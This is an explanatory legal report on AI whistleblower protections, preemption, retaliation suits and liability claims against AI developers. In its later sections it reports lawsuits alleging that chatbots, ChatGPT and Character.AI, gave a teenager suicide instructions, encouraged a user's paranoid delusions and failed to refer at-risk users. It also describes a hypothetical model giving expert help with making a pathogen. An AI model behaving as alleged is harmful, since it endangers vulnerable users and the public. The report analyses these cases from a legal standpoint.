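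Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts opportunities to pass bipartisan AI laws but expects divided government to make their scope and timing uncertain. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and has won a seat in the House, wants whistleblower protections in a wider federal law on AI safety. A separate House draft would make it easier for people to sue developers over harm from AI, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

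The White House opposed a Utah bill, HB 286, that would have let AI whistleblowers sue. It called the bill "unfixable" in a February 2026 letter, and the bill later died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). HB 286 also contained safety duties for developers, so the letter is weak evidence of how Trump would treat a bill that dealt only with retaliation.

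### Would Congress displace state retaliation claims?

S. 1792 has no preemption clause, so state whistleblower laws would probably continue to apply alongside it. Two House proposals could displace some state AI laws.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Sayidali and colleagues consider its whistleblower protections weaker than those in S. 1792. For three years, the act would also preempt state laws on AI model development, including the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. But it would preserve generally applicable laws, such as privacy and civil rights laws (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

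The draft was then split into separate bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the draft's rules on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. According to Broadband Breakfast, Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing their own requirements on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Neither Saxena nor Crowell & Moring mentions any whistleblower protections in the act.

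State whistleblower statutes that cover every industry, such as New York's section 740, would probably survive both proposals. SB 53's whistleblower sections are at greater risk because they apply only to frontier developers. A company could argue that the anonymous internal channel, with its quarterly reports to directors, is a form of incident reporting, but it would have more trouble arguing this about an employee's right to sue over her dismissal.

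The Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *English v. General Electric* (1990). Vera English, a technician at a nuclear fuel plant, reported safety violations and lost her job. The federal government controls nuclear safety, and a federal law already protected nuclear whistleblowers, but the Court still let her sue under state law. It reasoned that such suits had too little direct effect on nuclear safety decisions to conflict with federal control. AI employees could make the same argument, but clear wording in a preemption clause would override it.

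The sponsors may be trying to avoid that outcome. Broadband Breakfast reports that the act would let more protective state laws stand, according to a summary Trahan published on 19 November. A court would give more weight to the act's text than to a sponsor's summary, so employees would be safer if the act expressly preserved retaliation claims.

Preemption could also weaken state whistleblower laws indirectly. California's section 1102.5 protects employees who report violations of law, so they would have less to report if Congress removed SB 53's safety duties. Section 1102.5 also covers federal law, so if Congress replaced those duties with equivalent federal ones, employees could report breaches of the federal duties instead. The part of Illinois's Whistleblower Act that covers violations of the state's new AI law would not extend to federal replacements.

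In June, 203 state lawmakers signed a letter warning that the tech industry would use the Great American AI Act's freeze to challenge state laws in court. Even a company that lost such a challenge could delay an employee's case and make it more expensive.

### What advocates want Congress to add

Luskin wants S. 1792 to protect employees who report that a company has broken its own safety rules. She gives the example of OpenAI's allegedly rushed testing of GPT-4 Omni. Under the bill as written, an employee who reported rushed tests would have to connect them to a breach of federal law, a substantial and specific danger or a security lapse. With Luskin's change, the employee would only have to show that the company hadn't followed its written policy, which is much easier to prove. But companies might then write vaguer policies to give employees less to report.

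S. 1792 also offers whistleblowers no rewards. Luskin explains that Congress usually provides them only when it sets standards for a whole industry. Rewards normally come out of penalties, and without federal safety duties for AI companies there would be few penalties to share.

Sayidali and colleagues judge each bill by how well it addresses the specific ways AI companies keep insiders quiet. They find that the current bills do not yet address all the pressures on employees, and propose borrowing tools from other federal whistleblower laws. They credit SEC rules with targeting the tactics financial companies used to buy silence.

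S. 1792 would make a clause banning reports to Congress unenforceable, but it has no equivalent of the SEC's rule on agreements, so no agency could fine a company for putting the clause in a contract. A departing researcher who believed the clause was valid might still keep quiet. SB 53 requires companies to tell employees about their rights, but S. 1792 doesn't, so she might never learn that the clause was unenforceable.

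## How does a retaliation suit work, and what must each side prove?

Suppose a safety researcher in San Francisco works for a large frontier developer whose published framework promises a biological-risk test before every release. She finds that the company skipped the test for its newest model, and her own trials suggest that the model gives expert-level help with making a pathogen. She emails both findings to her manager. Two days later she sends her trial results to an outside nonprofit that evaluates the company's models. Six weeks after the email, the company fires her for mishandling confidential information.

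The case is invented, but it resembles OpenAI's dismissals of researchers in October 2026. KJZZ reported that those researchers called the stated reasons a pretext. If the researcher in the invented case sues, the court must answer four questions.

| Question | Who must prove it | How convincingly |
|---|---|---|
| Did the law protect her report? | The researcher | More likely than not |
| Did the company know about the report? | The researcher | More likely than not |
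| Did the report contribute to her dismissal? | The researcher | More likely than not |
| Would the company have fired her without the report? | The company | Clear and convincing evidence, which means highly probable |

She must also show that the company punished her, which nobody disputes here.

### Was her report protected?

Two California laws protect her email to her manager. SB 53's retaliation section, which FindLaw reproduces, covers both findings if she is a covered employee. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code covers only the skipped test, which is a breach of SB 53. Under both laws, she needs reasonable cause to believe what she reported, but she doesn't have to be right.

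Neither law protects what she sent to the nonprofit, because outside evaluators are not among the permitted recipients. According to Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), Section 1102.5 also does not apply when an employer acts against an employee for violating the confidentiality of trade secret information. SB 53's retaliation section has no such exception, so it would have been the safer law to rely on if she had sent the same results to the Attorney General and they contained trade secrets.

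The researcher has made one protected report and one unprotected disclosure about the same model in the same week. Most of the lawsuit will be about which of them led to her dismissal.

### Did the company know?

Her manager received the email, but the company may say that its security team made the decision and never saw the email.

A jury faced a similar problem when Trevor Murray, a researcher at the bank UBS, sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The jurors asked whether "UBS" meant only the person who made the final decision or also people who influenced it. The judge told them to consider whether anyone who knew about Murray's reports had affected the decision because of them, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024). Under that approach, the AI researcher could win this step by showing that her manager resented the email and urged the security team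 to investigate her.

Her case would be harder to prove if she had used SB 53's anonymous channel. Anonymity makes retaliation less likely, but if the company fired her anyway, she would have to prove it knew she had made the report.

Companies can also suspect the wrong person. Section 1102.5 forbids an employer from retaliating because it "believes that the employee disclosed or may disclose information". SB 53's section has no equivalent wording. If a company fires an employee it wrongly blames for an anonymous report, the employee might have a claim under section 1102.5 when the report concerned a violation of law, but probably not when it concerned only a danger.

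### Did the report contribute to the dismissal?

The leading California case was brought by Wallen Lawson, who looked after PPG's products in hardware stores. He said his supervisor had told him to tint slow-selling paint to colours that customers hadn't ordered. The store would then have to sell it at a deep discount, and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson complained to the company's ethics hotline and refused to take part. He was also missing his sales targets, and PPG fired him some months later. A federal judge rejected his claim before trial because he had not shown that PPG's stated reason, poor performance, was a pretext.

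In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (2022), Justice Kruger wrote for a unanimous California Supreme Court that the trial judge had used the wrong test. Under section 1102.6 of the Labor Code, an employee has to show only that whistleblowing was a contributing factor in the employer's action against her, even if the employer also had a genuine and lawful reason for it. SB 53 repeats section 1102.6 almost word for word, so courts will probably interpret it the same way.

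This helps the AI researcher a lot, because she did send the document. The test the federal judge used would require her to prove that the company's concern about the document was a cover story. Section 1102.6 lets her accept that the company was upset about it and still win this step by showing that the email was another reason.

She will probably have to prove this indirectly, since few managers write down that they are firing someone for raising concerns. National Law Review lists evidence that can help, including close timing, hostility to the report, and worse treatment than other employees received. She might show that she got a glowing review the month before the email, that her manager called her disloyal in a message, and that two colleagues sent documents to the same nonprofit and kept their jobs.

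The six-week gap could also help her, because a 2023 amendment to section 98.6 of the California Labor Code created a presumption in the employee's favour if the employer retaliates within 90 days of a protected act. Section 98.6 extends to conduct described in Chapter 5 of that part of the code, which contains section 1102.5. SB 53's whistleblower sections are in a separate Chapter 5.1, as Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2026) shows. The presumption therefore seems to cover her report of the skipped test but not her report of the danger. The company can rebut the presumption, and it could use the document as evidence.

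### Does she have to prove that the company meant to punish her?

The pending federal bill, S. 1792, takes its burdens of proof from the same aviation law as Sarbanes-Oxley, so Murray's case is a good guide to how courts would apply them.

Murray told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant his research on mortgage-backed securities. UBS fired him about a month after he reported this a second time, and a jury awarded him $903,300. An appeals court threw out the verdict because the judge had not required proof of "retaliatory intent". The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in 2024, holding that an employee does not need to prove retaliatory intent, which it took to mean something like ill will. A company that moves an employee to a worse job because of her report breaks the law even if her manager thinks she will be happier there.

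Justice Alito added in a separate opinion that intent still matters in the sense that the employee must show her report was one of the employer's reasons for acting against her. A company that fires someone without knowing about her report has not retaliated against her.

California may require whistleblowers to prove slightly more. Kruger wrote that liability under section 1102.6 "does require proof of retaliatory intent", but she did not define the phrase. If she meant only that the report must be one of the employer's reasons, the two courts agree. A company could argue that she meant more, and that a manager who acted without hostility is not liable in California.

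Murray still did not get his money, because the Second Circuit ordered a new trial in *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025), with one judge dissenting. The trial judge had told the jury that a contributing factor is one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire him. The majority rejected that wording and held that the report must actually help cause the dismissal. It gave the example of a company that fears a lawsuit and so consults its lawyers before firing a whistleblower. The report affects how the dismissal happens but does not make it more likely.

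Murray asked the Supreme Court to review his case again, and his *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025) counted eight federal appeals courts that use the broader wording. The Court refused on 24 November 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025), so the appeals courts still disagree. If Congress passed S. 1792, an employee suing in New York would probably face a stricter test than one suing in California, where the federal appeals court has used the broader wording. Kruger also quoted that wording in *Lawson*.

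### Would the company have fired her anyway?

If the researcher gets this far, the company has to prove its defence. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Murray*, it must show that it would have kept an "otherwise identical employee" who had made no protected report.

In the AI case, the jury should imagine a colleague with the same job and record who sent the same results to the same nonprofit but never emailed his manager. The company wins if it would have fired him too. Its defence is strong if a written rule clearly forbade the disclosure and it had already fired other people for similar ones. Its defence is weak if it usually gave a warning instead, or if it began investigating the employee the morning after her email.

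The high standard of proof can decide a close case. If the jurors think there is a 60% chance that the company would have fired the colleague, the researcher wins, because 60% does not meet the "clear and convincing" standard.

The case is harder when the report leads to the dismissal indirectly. Suppose the company reads her email, cancels the model and closes her team. UBS raised a similar example, in which a whistleblower's report drives away the only client he works for. The Court answered that the jury should ask whether the employer would have fired him if the client had left for some other reason. The AI company would likewise have a good defence if it would also have closed the team had it cancelled the model to save money.

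The same reasoning applies if she mentioned in her email that she planned to send her results to the nonprofit. The company would have learned about the disclosure from a protected report, so the jury should ask what the company would have done if it had found out another way, such as from its email logs.

A California company can raise this defence before trial, as Kruger noted. But the law firm AALRR's note for employers, *California Supreme Court Confirms Worker Friendly Evidentiary Standard for Whistleblower Retaliation Claims* (2022), warns that the burden of proof makes it exceptionally hard to end such a case early. On these facts, the outcome would probably depend on how the company had treated other people who shared documents.

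### What if she had told only the evaluator?

If the researcher had not emailed her manager, she would probably lose at the first step under both S. 1792 and California law. The company would not have to prove that it would have fired her anyway. It could even admit that it fired her for warning an outsider about the pathogen risk.

Her best remaining argument would rely on the words "may disclose" in section 1102.5. If a manager had written "she'll go to the Attorney General next", the employee could argue that the company fired her to prevent a report to the government. This argument would not help her if she had warned only about a danger, and the company would also rely on the trade-secret exception.

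If she had asked the nonprofit to pass her results to the Attorney General, she could also argue that it was her messenger. The aviation law expressly protects an airline worker when someone else makes a report at her request, according to the text in OSHA's *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century*. S. 1792 does not incorporate this rule, and SB 53 doesn't contain it either.

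A short email to her manager before she contacted the nonprofit would therefore have greatly improved her position by giving her a claim that the company had to answer. It would not have protected the disclosure itself.

### Court, arbitration and getting her job back early

The case may never reach a jury, because many employment contracts send disputes to a private arbitrator. Federal law generally requires courts to enforce such clauses, and SB 53 does not ban them. An arbitrator would apply the same burdens of proof, but the hearing would be private, so other employees might never learn that the company had retaliated. The loser would also have very limited grounds for appeal. S. 1792 would let the researcher insist on going to court. Sarbanes-Oxley already does, so an employee of a listed company could take at least her Sarbanes-Oxley claim to a jury.

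She could also complain to California's Labor Commissioner, but would normally have to do so within a year of the dismissal, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*.

The test for an early injunction under SB 53 is easier to meet than the one at trial. The court must grant appropriate relief if she shows "reasonable cause" to believe a violation has occurred, but the injunction can't stop the company from firing her for conduct "unrelated to the claim of the retaliation". The company will say the document is unrelated. She can reply that the document contains the same trial results as her email, and that the company's treatment of it is itself in dispute.

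Under the aviation law, the Labor Department has 60 days to decide whether to order the company to take a fired employee back, and the company's objections do not suspend such an order. The company might still rather pay her to stay home than give her access to its models again.

### Secret evidence and counterclaims

The researcher will probably need to show the court her trial results to prove that she had reasonable cause for her warning. The results may contain trade secrets, and perhaps instructions that would help someone make a pathogen. Courts can seal documents, close parts of a hearing and limit who sees the evidence. Sealing protects the company's secrets, but it also prevents the public from seeing the facts that made her speak up.

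Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, an employee who sues over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation of law may use trade secrets in the case if she files them under seal and otherwise discloses them only as the court orders. This protection applies to a suit over her report of the skipped test, but not to one over her report of the danger.

She should be careful about collecting evidence herself. The court can order the company to hand over relevant documents, whereas copying thousands of files on her last day gives the company a new complaint against her. If the company later discovers misconduct for which it would have fired her anyway, courts generally award lost pay only up to the date of the discovery and won't order the company to rehire her.

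The company can also countersue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement or misusing trade secrets. It would have trouble proving much loss if the nonprofit kept the results private, especially if the company had already given the nonprofit similar information. But the counterclaim could still be costly. If her agreement awards legal fees to the winner of a contract dispute, she could win her retaliation claim but lose the counterclaim and owe the company's legal fees for it.

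She might argue that the counterclaim is itself retaliation. That would be a good argument if the company had ignored similar disclosures by other people but a poor one if it routinely sued over them.

### What is the case worth?

The amount depends mainly on her unvested equity, the shares that would have become hers if she had stayed. Assume the following:

- Her salary was $400,000 a year.
- She had $3 million of unvested equity, which would have vested evenly over three years.
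- She spends nine months out of work and then joins a nonprofit that pays the same salary but offers no equity.
- She wins two years after her dismissal and doesn't return to the company.
- Her legal costs are $1.5 million, somewhat less than the $1.769 million in fees and costs that the trial judge awarded Murray.

She has lost $300,000 in salary. By the time she wins, $2 million of her equity would have vested, and the other $1 million would have vested over the following year. The table leaves out interest, taxes, legal fees, damages for distress, and punitive damages.

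| How the court treats her equity | California | S. 1792 |
|---|---|---|
| It awards nothing for equity | $310,000 | $600,000 |
| It treats all the equity as an ordinary loss | $3.31 million | $3.6 million |
| It treats the equity that would have vested before judgment as back pay | $3.31 million | $5.6 million |

The California figures include the maximum $10,000 penalty under section 1102.5, which goes to the employee. The federal figures include double her back pay. In the last row, a court doubles $2.3 million in salary and equity and adds the remaining $1 million as an ordinary loss.

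The federal bill would be worth about $2.3 million more to her than California law if a court counted the equity as back pay, but only $290,000 more if the court ignored it. S. 1792 does not define back pay, so Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence that says whether back pay includes equity.

The equity figure is also much less certain than the salary figure. If the shares tripled in value after her dismissal, her lost equity would be worth $9 million, and the two sides would argue over which date the court should use to value it. The company might say that her shares depended on her staying, and that it could lawfully have dismissed her before they vested. She would answer that she lost the chance to earn them because of unlawful retaliation.

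Her award also depends on her next job. If she had joined a rival after nine months and received equity worth $1 million a year, she would have lost only $750,000 in equity, and her award in California would fall to $1.06 million. Employees who sue over a dismissal usually have to make reasonable efforts to limit their losses, so the company could argue that she should not recover the full $3 million because she chose an employer that offers no equity.

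Equity also makes an early injunction more valuable. Each month away from the company costs her about $83,000 in equity, plus about $33,000 in salary until she finds work. If a court restored her job while the case continued, her shares might keep vesting, depending on the terms of the order.

Fee shifting is important because a suit can cost more than it recovers. Without the equity, she would spend $1.5 million to recover $310,000, and few people would bring that case at their own expense. If she wins, a California court may order the company to pay her legal fees, and S. 1792 would make that mandatory. If she loses, she may have to pay them herself unless her lawyers have agreed to be paid only if she wins.

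### Why both sides might settle

Suppose both sides think she has a 50% chance of winning in California, that a court would count all her equity, and that her lawyers will be paid only if she wins. Going to trial would then be worth about $1.7 million to her on average, and would cost the company about $3.9 million on average, including $1.5 million for its own lawyers. Both would be better off with a settlement between those amounts, although her lawyers would want a share. If a court would not count the equity, the least she should accept falls to about $155,000.

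Delay is another reason to settle. UBS fired Murray in February 2012. The 2025 ruling spared the bank from paying the jury's award and $1.77 million in legal bills, according to Claims Journal (2025). When the Supreme Court declined to revive the award that November, Murray's lawyer said they had first tried the case eight years earlier (Claims Journal, *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower’s Jury Award*, 2025).

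An AI company may offer the researcher a larger settlement if she agrees to stay silent. SB 53 forbids contracts that stop a covered employee from making protected reports, so the settlement should not be able to stop her from going to the Attorney General. But she no longer works for the company when she signs, and the company might argue that the ban covers only current employees. The company could probably still pay her not to speak to journalists or the nonprofit.

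Under the aviation law's procedure, the Secretary of Labor must be a party to any settlement reached while the Labor Department is handling the case, so an official can object to terms that would hide a danger. A private lawsuit in California has no similar check, so the researcher could accept the money and the public might never learn that the company had skipped the test.

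## Can people outside the company sue over AI safety failures?

People outside an AI company usually cannot sue it for breaking a frontier safety law. They can sue under older laws if its product injures them or a false statement about safety costs them money.

Illinois and New York expressly bar private suits over violations of their frontier AI laws, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes. California's SB 53 lets only the Attorney General seek its civil penalties, but it doesn't expressly bar private suits. California courts rarely infer a right to sue when a statute doesn't mention one, so a member of the public probably can't sue under SB 53 itself. Without an express bar, though, people might be able to sue over SB 53 violations under the state's consumer-protection law, which allows suits over some violations of other statutes.

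### How California chose public enforcement

Scott Wiener's first frontier safety bill, SB 1047, did not give the public a right to sue either. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and similar disasters. Much of the debate over enforcement was about when the Attorney General could sue.

Earlier versions of the bill let the Attorney General seek penalties for unsafe practices before anyone was hurt. Anthropic objected, and in August 2024 legislators restricted the main penalties to violations that had caused death, injury or property loss, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum for a first violation was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September, saying it singled out models by size and cost without considering whether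 people used them in risky settings.

Under SB 53, the Attorney General can seek penalties before anybody is hurt, but the penalties are smaller than under SB 1047, and the law imposes no general duty to take reasonable care. The lack of that duty also affects private plaintiffs. Someone injured in an attack could have argued that SB 1047 set the standard of care the developer owed her, but under SB 53 she has to rely mainly on what the developer promised in its own framework.

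### The right to sue over companion chatbots

California made a different choice for companion chatbots, which are designed to meet a user's social needs over many conversations. SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires their operators to have a protocol for preventing suicidal content and referring users at risk to a crisis service. An operator that knows a user is a minor must also remind the child at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

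Anyone injured by a violation can sue for a court order, legal fees, and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. The minimum award and legal fees make small cases affordable to bring. If a chatbot failed to refer a teenager to a crisis service and the family spent $600 on counselling as a result, few lawyers would take the case for just a share of that $600.

Private enforcement also suits these duties because a family can read the chat log and see whether the chatbot mentioned a crisis line.

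SB 243 is still narrow. A company could comply by following its protocol even if its chatbot had said something harmful earlier in the conversation. The family would then need to sue under one of the older laws in the table below.

| Route | Who can sue | How a broken safety promise helps | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Someone the model injured | It is evidence of carelessness | Proving that the carelessness caused the injury |
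| Product liability | Someone a defective product injured | It may show that the company knew of a danger or had a safer design | Whether the AI system is a "product" |
| Consumer protection | A customer who lost money | It may make the company's sales claims false, or its conduct unlawful | Showing that the promise affected the purchase |
| Securities fraud | An investor who lost money | It gives the court a specific statement to compare with the facts | Proving that the company knew, or recklessly ignored, that the statement was false |

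### Negligence and product liability

To win a negligence case, a plaintiff must show that the company owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and thereby caused her an injury that the law recognises, according to *Panel* (Keith, 2026), which reports on a congressional discussion of AI agents. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, says it remains unsettled whether AI developers have a duty to secure their models against contributing to harm (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

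Product liability is often easier for the plaintiff because she doesn't have to prove carelessness. She can argue that the design was defective or that the company failed to warn her of a danger. Under one California test, once she shows that the design caused her injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. That could greatly help a plaintiff who has no access to the company's internal tests.

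But product liability developed around physical goods. Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, says that courts have reached inconsistent results when applying product liability to software and AI. The European Union has tried to settle the question with its revised Product Liability Directive, which expressly treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

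American AI companies also have less protection from lawsuits than social media companies had. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally shields websites from liability for what their users post. In *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, Schonander and MacCarthy (2026) write that the law is generally thought not to cover generative AI, because a company's own model helps produce the content.

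### When a company breaks its own safety framework

Suppose the company that fired the safety researcher releases its model without running the biological-risk test it promised in its framework. An attacker then uses the model to make a pathogen, and a survivor sues the company in California.

The survivor's lawyers could argue that the skipped test makes the company presumptively negligent. California's Evidence Code allows that presumption when the defendant broke a statute, the violation caused the injury, the statute was meant to prevent that kind of injury, and the plaintiff belongs to the group it was meant to protect. She doesn't need a private right of action under SB 53, because she is suing for negligence and using the statute only to show what the company should have done. The company can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a reasonable company trying to obey the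 law would have done.

The argument would be much weaker for a family whose son killed himself after talking to the same model. The legislature wrote SB 53 to deal with catastrophes, so a court would probably decide that his death was not the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent. The family could still show the framework to a jury, since California courts accept a company's breach of its own safety rules as evidence of negligence, although not as proof. The framework would help only if the company had promised something in it that was relevant to suicide.

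A customer might be able to sue before anyone is hurt. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful" business practices. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the state's Supreme Court held that customers could use this law to sue over violations of a federal banking law, even though Congress had repealed the provision that let them sue under the banking law itself. The court distinguished this from a case in which the legislature had barred private suits. SB 53 is silent on private suits, so a customer could argue that she can ask a court to order the company to run the test it promised. The company would reply that the legislature left enforcement to the Attorney General.

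She would also have to show that she lost money because of the violation. If she had read the framework and paid $20 a month because of it, she might qualify, but very few subscribers read such documents. She could win a court order and perhaps some of her subscription fees, but not damages or SB 53's penalties. No court seems to have ruled on a suit like this.

Investors have a clearer way to sue. In *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) warn companies that plaintiffs will be able to compare the documents AI laws require with statements to shareholders. They cite a count of 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, more than double the number in 2023.

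The main example involves Cruise, a driverless-car company owned by General Motors. In October 2023, one of its cars struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, and the full account came out only after California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permit. Investors sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge let key claims proceed. He compared Cruise's public statements with the regulatory record and found that they differed enough to support allegations that Cruise had misled investors knowingly or recklessly.

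The judge also ruled that investors could not sue over Cruise's description of its cars as "fully driverless", because a reasonable investor would take it to mean only that nobody sat at the wheel. But they could sue over "Level 4 autonomy", because the industry has a technical definition of that term. By the same logic, investors could probably sue over a false claim that a company tests every model for biological risks before release.

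Connecticut requires companies to give officers and directors quarterly summaries of internal warnings about catastrophic risk. Pao and colleagues also see a danger for companies in this requirement. If a company told investors that a risk was small when its directors had just read three warnings about it, shareholders could use the summaries to argue that the company knew otherwise. California and Illinois require similar reports to directors.

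However, investors can sue only over financial losses, and they normally have to show that the share price fell when the truth came out. A skipped test that nobody discovers does not affect the share price. Even after a disaster, any damages go to shareholders, not to the people the model hurt.

Such suits could also make companies' public statements less informative. Pao and colleagues advise using plain, nontechnical language in public because courts are less likely to measure it against a specific definition. SB 53 limits how far large developers can follow that advice because it requires them to publish a framework, but they have some freedom to decide how specific their promises are.

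### The cases against Character.AI and OpenAI

The most important ruling so far on whether a chatbot is a product came in a Florida case. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of her claims proceed. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites the case as a sign that courts are beginning to apply product liability to AI.

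Conway treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for those about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others on undisclosed terms. The families avoided the risk of losing, but no appeals court decided whether Conway was right, and other judges do not have to follow her rulings.

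In the best-known case against OpenAI, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, sued the company and Sam Altman that August. They allege that ChatGPT gave their son detailed instructions for suicide and that OpenAI failed to warn parents of known dangers, according to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death and replied that Adam had suffered suicidal thoughts for years, had told ChatGPT that people around him ignored his cries for help, and had broken terms of service that forbid users to ask about suicide.

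The family has a good answer to the last point. A company can escape liability for misuse it could not have foreseen, but a rule against asking about suicide suggests that OpenAI foresaw such questions. The argument about Adam's earlier illness is harder to answer, because jurors could accept that ChatGPT made things worse and still disagree about whether he would have lived without it.

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate sued OpenAI in state court, and his estate sued it in federal court. In April 2026, a judge refused to dismiss the federal suit merely because of the state suit, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He did not decide whether ChatGPT was to blame. The state suit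 has joined a dozen others in a consolidated proceeding.

Adams is not known to have used ChatGPT in these events, so OpenAI cannot easily accuse her of misusing it. It can argue that it owed her no duty, or that her son's violence was the real cause of her death. The widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University faces a similar problem. She alleges that the suspect used ChatGPT to help plan the attack, according to DT Next's editorial *Product liability*.

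Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, announced three more suits against OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 October. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy who killed himself in April 2026. His parents say that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before his death and that OpenAI alerted nobody (LBCI, *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib*, 2026). Unlike Adam Raine, he died after SB 243 took effect, but a court might have to decide whether that law protects users abroad.

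Besides damages, the Habibs are asking for restrictions on children's access to ChatGPT until an independent party verifies that it is safe. If a court granted this, a private suit would have an effect close to that of a safety regulation.

Suits may change products even without a verdict. Thubron reports that after the Raines sued, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18. It is hard to know how much the suit contributed, because the death also drew heavy publicity and California was already considering SB 243. As of autumn 2026, no jury seems to have decided whether a chatbot caused a death.

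### What insiders contributed to these suits

Chat logs are the main evidence in the cases against OpenAI, and families can often get them from the victim's own phone or account. Information from inside the company has mostly helped the families argue that OpenAI knew about the danger.

The Raines' complaint, for example, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o into one week to launch before a rival Google product. This allegation draws on what employees told journalists in 2024. The complaint also cites the departures of senior safety researchers, including Jan Leike, who wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". It further alleges that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content and that nobody intervened.

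The flagged messages are probably the most useful of these to the family, because they concern Adam himself. The rushed testing helps their case only if a longer test would have found the fault that harmed him. Leike's statement described the company's general priorities. But evidence that managers knowingly ignored a danger could let a jury award punitive damages, which may far exceed the family's losses.

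Garcia similarly used Google's internal decisions in her complaint. She alleged that Google had refused, for safety reasons, to release a chatbot that Character.AI's founders built while working at Google. This allegation supported her claim that Google knew of the danger when it later helped Character.AI, and Conway let that claim proceed.

At this stage of a case, judges assume that a plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so a newspaper's account of what unnamed employees said can help a complaint survive. At trial, the family would usually need testimony from those employees or company documents that confirm the account. Once the case gets past the early motions, the family can demand those documents and question staff under oath.

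Investors who sue depend on insiders even more. A 1995 federal law generally prevents them from demanding documents until a judge finds their complaint strong enough, and requires them to plead specific facts suggesting that the company knew its statement was false. Their lawyers therefore often look for former employees who will describe what managers knew.

An employee who voluntarily helps a plaintiff takes a risk. A family's lawyer is not on SB 53's list of recipients, so an engineer who gave the lawyer test results could not sue for retaliation under that law. She would be safer giving evidence under a court order.

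### Why a catastrophe is harder to sue over

The chatbot suits have an identified victim, a record of what the model wrote, and losses small enough for a large company to pay. A suit over a possible catastrophe may lack all of these.

If a San Francisco resident learns that a developer skipped its biological-risk test, she cannot sue for negligence, because she has not been harmed. Federal courts also require a plaintiff to have standing, which means a concrete injury that the court can remedy. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked thousands of people as possible terrorists. The Supreme Court held that the 6,332 whose reports the agency had not sent to any business could not sue for damages, because the harm they risked had not occurred. A court can order a company to stop something that threatens imminent harm, but the resident would struggle to show that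 a biological attack was likely and would probably hurt her.

An attorney general can act earlier than a private plaintiff. In its suit over the Hugging Face attack, for example, California does not have to show that any particular resident was hurt.

Victims of an attack would still have to prove what caused it. The attackers might have used three companies' models and a textbook, and each company could argue that the attack would have succeeded without its help. If the attackers had downloaded a model and run it on their own computers, there might be no chat log. Courts can also treat a deliberate crime as the real cause of the harm. In a 2023 statement to senators, the Institute for Law & AI warned that existing law would do too little to deter malicious and criminal misuse of AI.

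Lawsuits also deter too little when the damage could exceed what the developer can pay. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that does $500 billion of harm, and the developer could pay at most $50 billion. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the developer expects to pay only $500 million, even if victims can prove everything. It would therefore have no financial reason to spend $1 billion on a precaution that removed the risk, even though the precaution would prevent $5 billion of expected harm.

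One response is strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was careful. The editorial in DT Next compares this to the rule that a tiger's owner must pay if it bites a neighbour, however well he guarded it. *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, would apply strict liability to catastrophic harm from frontier models. Victims would not have to prove what a reasonable developer would have done, but they would still have to show that the model contributed to the disaster, and the developer still could not pay more than it had.

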